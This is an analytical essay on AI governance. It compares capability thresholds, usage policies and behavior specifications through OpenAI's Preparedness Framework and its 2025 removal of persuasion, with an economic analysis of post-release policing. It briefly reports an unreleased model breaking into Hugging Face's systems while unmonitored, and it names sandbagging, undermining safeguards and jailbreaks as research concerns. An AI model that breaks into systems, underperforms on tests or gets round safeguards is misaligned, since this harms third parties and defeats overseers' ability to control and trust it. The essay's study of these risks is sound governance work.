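# Usage Policies and Model Behavior Rules as Substitutes for Capability Thresholds

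## What are capability thresholds, usage policies and model behavior specifications?

Companies that develop large AI models publish rules meant to keep those models from causing harm. Three kinds have become common. A model behavior specification describes how a model should respond to requests, and the developer trains the model to match that description. A capability threshold is a specified level of ability that obliges the developer to act once a model reaches it. Developers set their thresholds, and the tests and safeguards that go with them, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. A usage policy is the part of the customer's contract that covers what people may do with the model, and the developer enforces it with warnings, blocks and account bans.

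For some dangers, a developer uses all three. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models to refuse help with biological weapons, prohibits such use, and tests its major models for the ability to give that help. For other dangers, a developer may rely on behavior rules and policing alone. OpenAI has treated persuasion this way since April 2025, when it removed it from its threshold system. Google DeepMind, by contrast, later added a threshold for harmful manipulation. These different choices raise the question of whether rules and policing protect people as well as a threshold does.

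A model behavior specification guides training, capability thresholds apply during development and up to release, and a usage policy governs what customers do after release. OpenAI publishes all three, which makes it a convenient example to follow through these stages.

### Behavior specifications: a target for training

OpenAI's specification is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024. Most of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of instructions to the model, and each instruction has a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. OpenAI calls this ordering the chain of command. From the top down, the levels are:

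- Root: rules that come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies. No developer or user can override them, and neither can OpenAI's own messages to the model. Most are prohibitions, covering such things as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaches of the law.
- System: rules that OpenAI sets in the Spec or through messages it adds to a conversation. It can vary them by product or by the user's age.
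- Developer: instructions from the businesses and programmers who build their own applications on OpenAI's models.
- User: instructions from the person in the conversation.
- Guideline: defaults that context alone can displace. A user who asks for a realistic pirate voice has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

Web pages, quoted text and the output of software tools have no authority by default. The model should treat a command it finds there as information.

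OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) illustrates this ordering with two cases. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should prioritize the hard rule against it. If a user asks for a comic insult, the model should generally comply, because only a default against abuse applies. The level of a prohibition on a dangerous use matters as much as its wording, because a root rule covers every business that builds on the model, while an explicit request for something else overrides a user-level default.

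A rule's level can also change. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The section on controlling the side effects of the model's actions did move from root level to user level. Mowshowitz relays a judgment that this makes no functional difference, but the move shows that a rule can lose its protection from override while staying in the text.

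A model behavior specification does not guarantee how a model behaves. OpenAI describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and usually writes it to run up to three months ahead of current behavior. It gives four reasons why its models fall short. Training may lag behind changes to the text, or accidentally teach behavior that contradicts it. No training process can cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in situations unlike those it trained on. OpenAI tracks the gap with a set of test scenarios. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a Reuters report, cites the company's statement that current models do not yet fully meet the October 2026 version.

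Unfamiliar situations are harder to address than a lag, which more training can close. They also matter most for misuse, because people who want a forbidden answer look for phrasings the developer did not anticipate.

### Capability thresholds: from threat model to board committee

A capability threshold is based on what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. OpenAI first issued its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised changes to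 the framework because the company's models had grown so much stronger.

OpenAI first decides which capabilities to track. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to severe harm, and evaluations must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe in the sense above, and either immediate or beyond remedy. It must also be net new, meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI chose three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

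For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model describing who might cause what harm and how. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves it. OpenAI uses the threat model to set two thresholds. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and a Critical capability opens a qualitatively new route to severe harm. OpenAI's definitions, shortened, are as follows.

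| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production cycle of a biological threat without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal |
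| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

OpenAI describes its capability thresholds in words and uses numbers only in the evaluations. Before release, every model within the framework's scope takes automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance to signal that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. More expensive studies, called deep dives, can follow. These include experts trying to extract dangerous help, laboratory work, and assessments by outside evaluators. OpenAI aims to measure what a capable attacker could get out of the model, so it uses the best available tools and a version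 of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The measurement therefore deliberately leaves out the refusals added by behavior training. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. It judges all the evidence together, including the quality of the tests, so a score does not automatically decide the outcome.

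After a High finding, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report that identifies how the planned release could cause severe harm, matches safeguards to each route, describes how well they work, and estimates the remaining risk. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that they cannot extract the capability, that monitoring will stop them before the harm becomes unacceptable, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The framework includes possible measures for such claims, such as how long OpenAI takes to fix a known jailbreak (a trick for getting round refusals) or whether a tester can open several accounts undetected. OpenAI must have High-level safeguards in place before release. Critical capability requires safeguards during development too, and version 2 commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

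The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or proposes stronger safeguards or different release conditions. It also considers how much risk other companies' models already create. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

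OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. That person can accept or reject the recommendation, or decide without the group's participation, and also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts may advise if the group asks them to, but OpenAI's own managers or directors make every decision.

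OpenAI had no model at the Critical level when it wrote version 2. It first reported one on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, which rated the cybersecurity abilities of a model called Astra as Critical. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier checkpoint, requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, may continue.

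### Usage policies: a contract with the customer

A usage policy binds the customers who accept it in return for access to a model, and it can cover conduct that the model cannot detect. OpenAI points out that a model rarely has information about a user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer. For example, OpenAI had a ban on political campaigning when it issued version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. A student could request a paragraph praising a candidate for homework, and a campaign could request the same paragraph for ten thousand leaflets, but only the campaign would break the policy.

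Enforcement depends on detecting violations. In outline, automated classifiers scan requests, responses and patterns of use. The system blocks some requests and passes others to human reviewers, who may investigate the account behind them. The mildest sanction is a warning. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, gives a November 2026 example from child protection, where ChatGPT now issues warnings and temporarily pauses access. For usage policy violations more generally, OpenAI lists blocks on users and whole organizations, which may lead to permanent bans. Because a banned customer may open a new account, the company also lists identity checks as a possible safeguard.

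A developer's ability to enforce its usage policy depends on its contract with the customer. It can withdraw its service from a customer who breaks the policy, but it has no account to close when someone runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

The threshold procedure also uses bans and refusals. OpenAI lists training to refuse, usage monitoring and account bans among the safeguards that could justify releasing a model with High capability, so the two approaches share most of their tools. Under a threshold, OpenAI has to satisfy itself before release that the refusals and bans work well enough against a specified harm. The framework doesn't require this finding when OpenAI uses them for a risk outside the Tracked Categories.

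### Persuasion, harmful manipulation and influence operations

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do, whether honestly or dishonestly. Few people would want to prevent a chatbot from persuading a hesitant patient to get vaccinated by presenting accurate evidence.

Harmful manipulation deceives people or exploits a weakness, and it causes harm. A clear example is a chatbot that plays on a lonely user's fear of abandonment until the user hands over savings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document covering the company's duties under Californian and European rules, uses a broader definition based on the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and explicitly includes using models for influence operations.

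An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shift public opinion or political behavior. For example, a government office might run several hundred fake accounts that pose as local voters and use a model to write their comments. The operation would deceive people about who was speaking even if every comment were true. It might also persuade nobody. Evaluators who test how persuasive a model is are therefore looking for something different from investigators who look for fake accounts.

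### Four tests for comparing the instruments

Four questions make it possible to compare a threshold with a usage policy or a behavior rule, whatever the danger.

1. Is there a check before release? The developer must examine the model for the risk in question before customers get it, and a bad result must be able to delay or stop the release. An evaluation run purely for information, with no decision hanging on it, meets only half of this test.

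2. Is there a measurable trigger? Someone must have written down in advance a result or event that obliges the developer to act. The wording must be precise enough that informed people with the same evidence would usually agree on whether the trigger has occurred. It could be a score in an evaluation or something that investigators find after release.

3. Are outsiders told? Regulators, researchers or the public must learn what the developer looked for, what it found and what it did, including when safeguards failed. A duty to report counts for more than a habit of reporting, since a company can quietly drop a habit.

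4. Does anyone answer for failure? An identifiable person or body must have had the authority to prevent the failure, and someone else must be able to impose a consequence, such as reversing the decision or levying a penalty.

All four concern procedure. A developer could miss a serious harm despite passing them all, or could fail them all and avoid harm by luck, so any available evidence about actual outcomes has to count separately.

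## Why did OpenAI take persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, when it issued version 2. It said that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's new criteria and that many of these risks needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed, so outsiders have had to infer it. The most likely candidates are severity and measurability, though both are open to dispute.

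### Persuasion in the first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a group covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI presented them as an attempt at a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The persuasion category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

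OpenAI rated models on a four-level scale, based on the quality of human persuasion they could match with almost no human effort. Strong persuasion normally takes people a lot of work, such as holding a long personal conversation or producing a polished podcast.

| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
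| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human work, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

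OpenAI did not define "country-wide change agent". The leader of a national mass movement would presumably qualify.

Each model received two ratings in each category, one before safeguards and one after. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or lower. A High rating before safeguards required OpenAI to tighten security so that nobody could steal the model and run it without safeguards. At a Critical rating, OpenAI needed dependable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks on its own.

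OpenAI's first worked example of the procedure was a High rating in persuasion. In the scenario, a monthly report rates a newly trained model High. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, which blocks release and triggers security measures against groups likely to steal the model, including foreign disinformation groups. Staff propose safeguards, the advisory group and OpenAI's leadership approve them, and the board does not overrule the decision. Further tests put the model at Medium with the safeguards in place. An outside audit confirms the result, if OpenAI can find a qualified auditor, and OpenAI releases the model.

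No released model tested this procedure for persuasion. GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 came out between May 2024 and February 2025, and OpenAI rated all three Medium. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached that level when OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion.

The gap between Medium and High matters a great deal for influence operations, because a Medium model can already write the many ordinary comments needed to run several hundred fake accounts. The beta framework allowed OpenAI to release such a model without adding any safeguard against persuasion. Usage policies and investigations were therefore the main protection against this kind of misuse even while persuasion had a threshold, since the threshold was meant for the rarer case of a model with extraordinary powers of persuasion.

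The beta framework did connect policing with testing in one useful way, since OpenAI planned to consider observed misuse when it updated a model's ratings. The framework's sample scorecard for persuasion included the share of users engaged in political persuasion and a check for electoral campaigns relying on OpenAI's models. Investigators' findings after release could therefore have affected a rating that controlled release.

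### What changed in April 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it was revising the framework and described the changes as refinements to "our risk thresholds, mitigation strategies, and more". The beta framework required any team proposing a change to send the Safety Advisory Group a summary of the evidence for and against it. OpenAI's public explanation for dropping persuasion was limited to one boxed passage in version 2 and a change log entry.

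OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. All three already existed, so the change removed a check before release and left the other protections as they were. OpenAI also said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities and their effects on users' emotional well-being, but it did not tie any release decision to that research.

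OpenAI's argument about society has some force, because a campaign that cannot use ChatGPT can use another company's model or an open-weight one, so OpenAI cannot prevent AI persuasion by holding back its own releases. But the same is true of cyberattacks, and OpenAI kept that threshold. The societal measures it cited were also narrow. It pointed to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops a standard for recording where digital content came from, and to its support for bills in Florida and California on the provenance of AI content. Provenance records can help people spot a fabricated video, but they offer little help to someone whose opinion shifts over weeks of private conversation with what they know is a chatbot.

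Version 2 keeps parts of the persuasion category under other names. One Research Category covers models that undermine their own safeguards, with deception as one example. Another covers models that carry out long tasks without direction, including social engineering where the task calls for it. Both concern what a model might do by itself, but OpenAI dropped the part about people using a model to change other people's minds.

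### The five criteria applied to persuasion

Persuasion probably meets the plausibility criterion, since OpenAI asks only for a possible causal path. For example, thousands could die if a hostile government used a model to talk millions of people out of a vaccine during a deadly epidemic. This path is indirect, because each death would depend on the choices of people who also hear from doctors, relatives and journalists, but it is possible.

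Measurability is much harder to establish. OpenAI had tested persuasion and published ratings, so it could evidently measure something, but the results have to track the potential for severe harm closely. An experiment can show that a model's essay changes readers' opinions without showing whether the model could swing a national election, which no company could acceptably test. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, quoted anonymously in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), considered persuasion difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

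OpenAI accepts indirect measurements in biology, where its automated tests use proxies because checking the real outcome would mean building a weapon. But whether a laboratory protocol works doesn't depend on who reads it, while the effect of a political message varies with the audience, the messenger and what the other side is saying. Persuasion plausibly failed this criterion in 2025, though better tests could change that.

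The harms that OpenAI listed for High persuasion in 2023, to elections and democratic outcomes, mostly fall outside the framework's definition of severe harm unless they lead to violence or economic collapse. A rigged election might kill nobody, let alone thousands, and no economist could easily show that it cost hundreds of billions of dollars. To steal $200 billion through fraud, scammers would have to take, for example, $10,000 from each of 20 million people. OpenAI's own explanation suggests that severity was the reason for the removal. It wrote that the framework concerns risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria.

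Severity cannot fully explain the removal, however. The beta framework was also limited to risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals", and OpenAI included persuasion among them. The new figure of thousands is more precise than "many", but the scale of harm is roughly the same. The criterion also requires only a plausible threat model somewhere within the capability area, not that current models pose the threat. A model at the old Critical level, able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, could persuade people to commit violence or hand over control of weapons. If such a model is possible, persuasion meets the criterion.

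OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement makes the exclusion of persuasion harder to understand. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI research could have severe consequences that are "hard-to-predict". Those harms are indirect and unspecified. Mass persuasion could cause harm just as indirectly, but OpenAI did not explain why it treated the two differently. It may have thought self-improvement was easier to measure or likely to arrive sooner.

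AI persuasion seems to meet the "net new" criterion almost by definition, provided that cheaper conversations actually lead to the severe harm. The criterion also covers scale and cost, and the beta framework defined persuasive capability by a collapse in cost. Governments ran propaganda campaigns long before OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but a small group in 2021 could not afford individual conversations with ten million voters, and with a capable model it might.

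In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz wrote that the only technical ground he could find for the exclusion was the last criterion, that the harm be immediate or irremediable. Beliefs usually change slowly, and people can correct them. Goldman and Kahn, for example, mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Mowshowitz agreed that it makes sense to leave out harms that society can deal with after they begin, but objected that persuasion can prevent society from responding. People influenced by a very persuasive model might not want anyone to intervene, and the model could convince them, or other AI systems, that it was not especially persuasive.

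This objection is strong when applied to a Critical model but weak when applied to the models of 2025, whose users also talked to other people and read other sources. OpenAI's wording also leaves unclear whether the outcome is a misled population or the deaths that follow, and either reading is reasonable. In the vaccine example, health officials have some time to respond to a misled population before people die, but nobody can reverse the deaths.

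### Why not a Research Category?

Even if persuasion fails one or more criteria, that does not explain why OpenAI left it out of the framework altogether, because Version 2 created Research Categories for capabilities that fall short of the criteria but could cause or contribute to severe harm. The five Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

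For these areas, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work toward rigorous evaluations, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It also promises to review the latest research periodically. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results and considers whether to recommend changes to the framework or company practice. A Research Category can therefore become a Tracked Category as the evidence improves.

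In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the Research Categories, partly because it could not study them fully without access to classified information. OpenAI treated the difficulty of measurement as a reason to keep working on the nuclear risk inside the framework. If persuasion's main problem was also measurement, the Research Categories would have suited it too. To exclude it from both lists, OpenAI needed to believe either that persuasion had no real potential to contribute to severe harm or that preparing for it was not yet worth the effort, but it stated neither belief.

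The loss should not be exaggerated. "Where feasible" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, and Research Categories have no deadlines. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's commitment to publish evaluation results with major releases mentions only Tracked Categories. He also found it unclear whether, or when, the company would measure capabilities in the Research Categories. Persuasion mainly lost regular review by the Safety Advisory Group, whose job included asking whether the evidence had changed.

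### Reactions

Reactions to the removal were more divided than the headlines suggested. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy and governance at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI seemed to be moving toward either treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue or folding it into its existing rules for models and users. Krishna did not condemn this, and thought it remained to be seen how it would work in politics, where AI's persuasive abilities were still contested.

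Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organization, said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems approached them. The Medium ratings for persuasion give her concern some support. But OpenAI kept biology and cybersecurity in the framework while warning that its models would soon be capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm. If it had wanted to drop the risks closest to a threshold, those were better candidates than persuasion, where a model still had to go from being as persuasive as an op-ed writer to being as persuasive as a national figure before the framework required action.

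Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the downgrade was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models, and he wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. A commercial motive is possible, but removing persuasion did not let OpenAI release any product that the category had been blocking, because the framework already allowed the release of models rated Medium. OpenAI could benefit later by not having to delay a model that reached High, and in the meantime it saved the cost of running the tests, but neither benefit is evidence of its motive.

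Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion might be existentially dangerous to children, to people who understand little about AI, or to people in authoritarian states. This is a good argument for strict rules on how chatbots treat vulnerable users, but a less convincing one for restoring the old threshold. That threshold measured whether a model could persuade typical readers or a whole country, so a model rated Medium could manipulate a lonely teenager without coming near High.

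Mowshowitz made the most demanding case for keeping the category. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the beta framework, and one that other companies' frameworks lacked. He accepted that much of the everyday harm called for a social response, but he saw no way for society to cope once people were talking to a model at the Critical level, or even at High. By this reasoning, a developer has to measure persuasion well before it becomes dangerous. He did not claim that the danger had arrived, and had rated GPT-4-Turbo, a model from November 2023, at about 1.5 for persuasion on a numerical version of the old scale, where Low was 1 and Critical was 4.

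The best reply is that early measurement helps only if the measurements are meaningful. If a developer cannot tell High from Medium, a threshold may produce reassuring ratings that nobody should rely on. For related reasons, the anonymous researcher thought it reasonable to leave malicious persuasion to the terms of service. This reply weakens the case for making persuasion a Tracked Category, but not the case for making it a Research Category, where the work would aim to find better measurements.

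Stein-Perlman thought that dropping persuasion "seems right". He was not very concerned about AI changing people's views, which he took to be OpenAI's focus, and somewhat more concerned about manipulation and deception. His distinction points to a flaw in the old category, which could give the same score to a model that convinces voters with accurate evidence and one that convinces them with invented evidence. A threshold for harmful manipulation would have addressed this concern better than keeping the category unchanged or deleting it.

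He also identified a serious weakness in how the beta framework judged safeguards. OpenAI planned to repeat its capability tests on the safeguarded model and see whether the rating fell. A model trained to refuse political requests would score poorly on such a test while remaining just as persuasive for anyone with a jailbreak. Version 2 corrected this by judging safeguards on whether they hold up against determined misuse. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI also ignored the beta framework's commitments to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse and to have independent auditors check its ratings. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized version 2 for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

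The restriction OpenAI removed was therefore weaker than the 2023 text suggests. If persuasion had stayed in the framework, version 2 would have required a Safeguards Report for a High finding. Mowshowitz welcomed version 2's greater detail about safeguards for High models, its clearer biological thresholds, and its requirement that OpenAI publicly acknowledge any relaxation prompted by a rival's release. He still considered it a step backward overall, partly because OpenAI had removed both persuasion and the beta framework's category for unknown risks. Stein-Perlman was glad that the unknown-risk category was gone because he thought it had never made sense.

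### The 2026 rewrite

OpenAI is now revising the framework again, for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was doing so after it found that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring that model at the time because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

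In its own statement that day, OpenAI said it would change the framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. The statement did not mention persuasion. When OpenAI first disclosed its concern about Astra earlier that month, it described the framework's purpose in terms of the areas the framework has covered since April 2025.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. It wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But when it confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached that level, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. Persuasion therefore remains outside the framework, although OpenAI has covered harmful manipulation since May 2026 in a separate document about its legal obligations. Nothing OpenAI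 has said about the rewrite suggests that it plans to bring persuasion back, and the pressure for change comes from models that break into computer systems.

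## When can stopping misuse after release replace a check before release?

For most everyday risks, people can act without permission but must pay for the harm they cause. Drivers don't need approval for each journey, but they or their insurers pay if they hit someone. The operator of a nuclear power station has to satisfy a regulator before switching it on. A developer choosing between a usage policy and a capability threshold faces a similar choice between responding to misuse after release and checking the model beforehand. Economists worked out much of the logic of this choice long before large language models existed.

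### The economics of acting before or after harm

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling accidents. Under liability, a party pays for harm after causing it. Under safety regulation, it must meet a standard whether or not any harm occurs. He identified four factors that decide which works better:

- Knowledge: if the party running the activity understands the risk better than a regulator does, liability lets it choose suitable precautions.
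- Ability to pay: a party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.
- Chance of escaping suit: the same is true of a party that victims may never identify or sue.
- Administrative cost: courts have work to do only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to check everyone.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) expresses the second and third factors mathematically. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, the best x for society minimizes x + p(x)h. But the company can lose only its assets, y, and faces a lawsuit only with probability q, so it minimizes x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), as if the harm were q · min(h, y). For example, if a company has $20 billion in assets, could do $200 billion in harm, and has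 a 50% chance of being sued, it takes the precautions suited to a harm of $10 billion.

Courts can correct for a low chance of suit by raising damages, as Shavell explained in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). If victims sue only half the time, doubling damages restores the incentive to take care. Higher damages don't help when the company couldn't pay even the ordinary amount, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of this problem, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). OpenAI defines "severe harm" as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which few companies could pay. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, argues that the possible harms are also too unpredictable for liability to make developers account for the full risk.

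Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Low-risk parties then take too much care, and high-risk parties take too little.

### What changes when the developer does the policing

A capability threshold resembles regulation in that it applies before release, although the developer writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. A usage policy resembles liability, but the penalty is much weaker because a banned customer loses an account and pays no damages. A government office running several hundred fake voters might lose a few subscriptions, and it can try to open new ones. The prospect of a ban therefore does little to deter a determined operator. Bans protect people mainly by interrupting an operation, so their value depends on how much harm occurs before the ban and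 how much continues afterward.

Policing misuse after release also has less of a cost advantage than Shavell's theory might suggest. Shavell (2012) showed that the legal rule of negligence is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts examine conduct only after harm occurs. But a developer's classifiers must constantly scan ordinary conversations, while its capability tests run once per release. Human investigators keep some of the cost advantage because they can study a few suspicious accounts closely.

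Before release, a developer knows more about its model than anyone else does, but little about who will use it and how. Policing misuse after release gives it that information. The developer can learn from early incidents of a familiar kind of misuse, such as spam, because the harm they do is tolerable. Learning the same way about an unprecedented catastrophe would allow too much harm, and OpenAI acknowledges in the Preparedness Framework that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

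### Four conditions for relying on policing

If bans work by interruption, policing after release can replace a check before it when four conditions hold.

Stopping misuse after release can replace a check before release only if the harm builds slowly enough for investigators to act while most of it is still avoidable. It is also a poor substitute when a single success would be catastrophic, because catching 95% of attempts could still let one through.

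Someone also has to be able to detect the violation. Shavell noted that liability works well when victims naturally see how they were harmed. A pedestrian knows that a car hit them, but a voter fooled by someone posing as a neighbor has no reason to complain, so the developer must find the operation without the victim's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes monitoring and filtering tools as imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat them.

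The other two conditions are that, once misuse is discovered, people can repair the harm already done and the developer can withdraw the capability from the offender. OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be immediate or impossible to remedy partly covers speed and repair, but none of its five criteria addresses whether investigators would notice the misuse.

The three dangers below differ a good deal on these conditions, assuming in each case that the model runs on the developer's own servers.

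| Condition | Influence operations | Help with biological weapons | Help with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm builds slowly | Usually, except just before a vote | Preparation may take months, but an outbreak can spread quickly | Spying can last months; sabotage can take minutes |
| Someone can see violations | Partly: the text looks ordinary, but patterns of use may not | Often poorly: requests can resemble legitimate research | Partly: defenders make many of the same requests |
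| People can repair the harm | Partly: beliefs can change, but a country rarely reruns an election | No, for deaths | Partly: backups restore systems but do not recover secrets |
| The developer can withdraw access | Yes, but published posts remain | The user keeps what they have learned | Yes, if the attack needs the model throughout; no, if the attacker already has working code |

Biological weapons are the clearest case for a check before release. Banning a user doesn't remove what they have already learned, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Monitoring could help, since a novice might need months of assistance, leaving time to detect them, but if it failed, the deaths could not be reversed.

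For cyberattacks, whether stopping misuse after release is enough depends more on the particular use. A developer can reasonably police small-scale phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) after release, because each success does limited damage and victims often discover it. At the Critical level, OpenAI is concerned that one actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, in which case having banned other attackers would matter very little.

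Persuasion meets the conditions better than either, at least when the danger is a long-running influence operation. This is a reasonable argument for the approach OpenAI chose in 2025. Its weak point is that influence operations can go unnoticed, and the more that do, the weaker the argument is.

### How much does faster detection help?

Suppose many influence operations use a model, and each reaches 10,000 new people a day. Investigators stop half of them after 30 days. The other half run undetected for 300 days and then end on their own.

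The half of operations that are stopped reach 300,000 people each, and the half that go unseen reach 3 million each. The average is 0.5 × 300,000 + 0.5 × 3,000,000, or 1.65 million people per operation. The unseen operations account for 91% of the people reached.

Now suppose the developer improves its enforcement in one of two ways, or that some banned operators return:

| Change to the example | Average reach per operation | Difference |
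|---|---|---|
| None | 1,650,000 | |
| Investigators need 15 days instead of 30 | 1,575,000 | 75,000 fewer |
| Investigators stop 75% of operations instead of 50% | 975,000 | 675,000 fewer |
| Half of the stopped operations return at once and run unseen for the remaining 270 days | 2,325,000 | 675,000 more |

Even halving the delay reduces the average reach by less than 5%. Each additional percentage point of operations caught lowers it by 27,000 people, so catching three more operations in every hundred reduces reach more than acting twice as fast. Returning operators can also cancel a large improvement in detection, because when a ban lasts only a day, the operation continues where investigators cannot see it.

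The result depends on the assumptions. If investigators already caught 99% of operations, halving the delay would cut average reach by almost half. Unseen operations might also be smaller than the ones investigators find, perhaps because their operators keep them small to avoid attention. And reach is a poor measure of harm, since many people scroll past a fake comment without reading it.

The developer can count the accounts it bans and measure how long they were active, but it can only estimate how many operations it missed, which is the most important number in the example. A rising number of bans might reflect better detection or more misuse, so the available records of actual enforcement need careful reading.

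Safeguards built into the model have an advantage here because they also affect operations that nobody detects. If better refusals reduced every operation's daily reach by 10%, the average would fall by 165,000, more than twice the reduction from halving the delay. A developer can train such refusals without any capability threshold, but only a threshold would require it to check before release that they work.

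### Open-weight models

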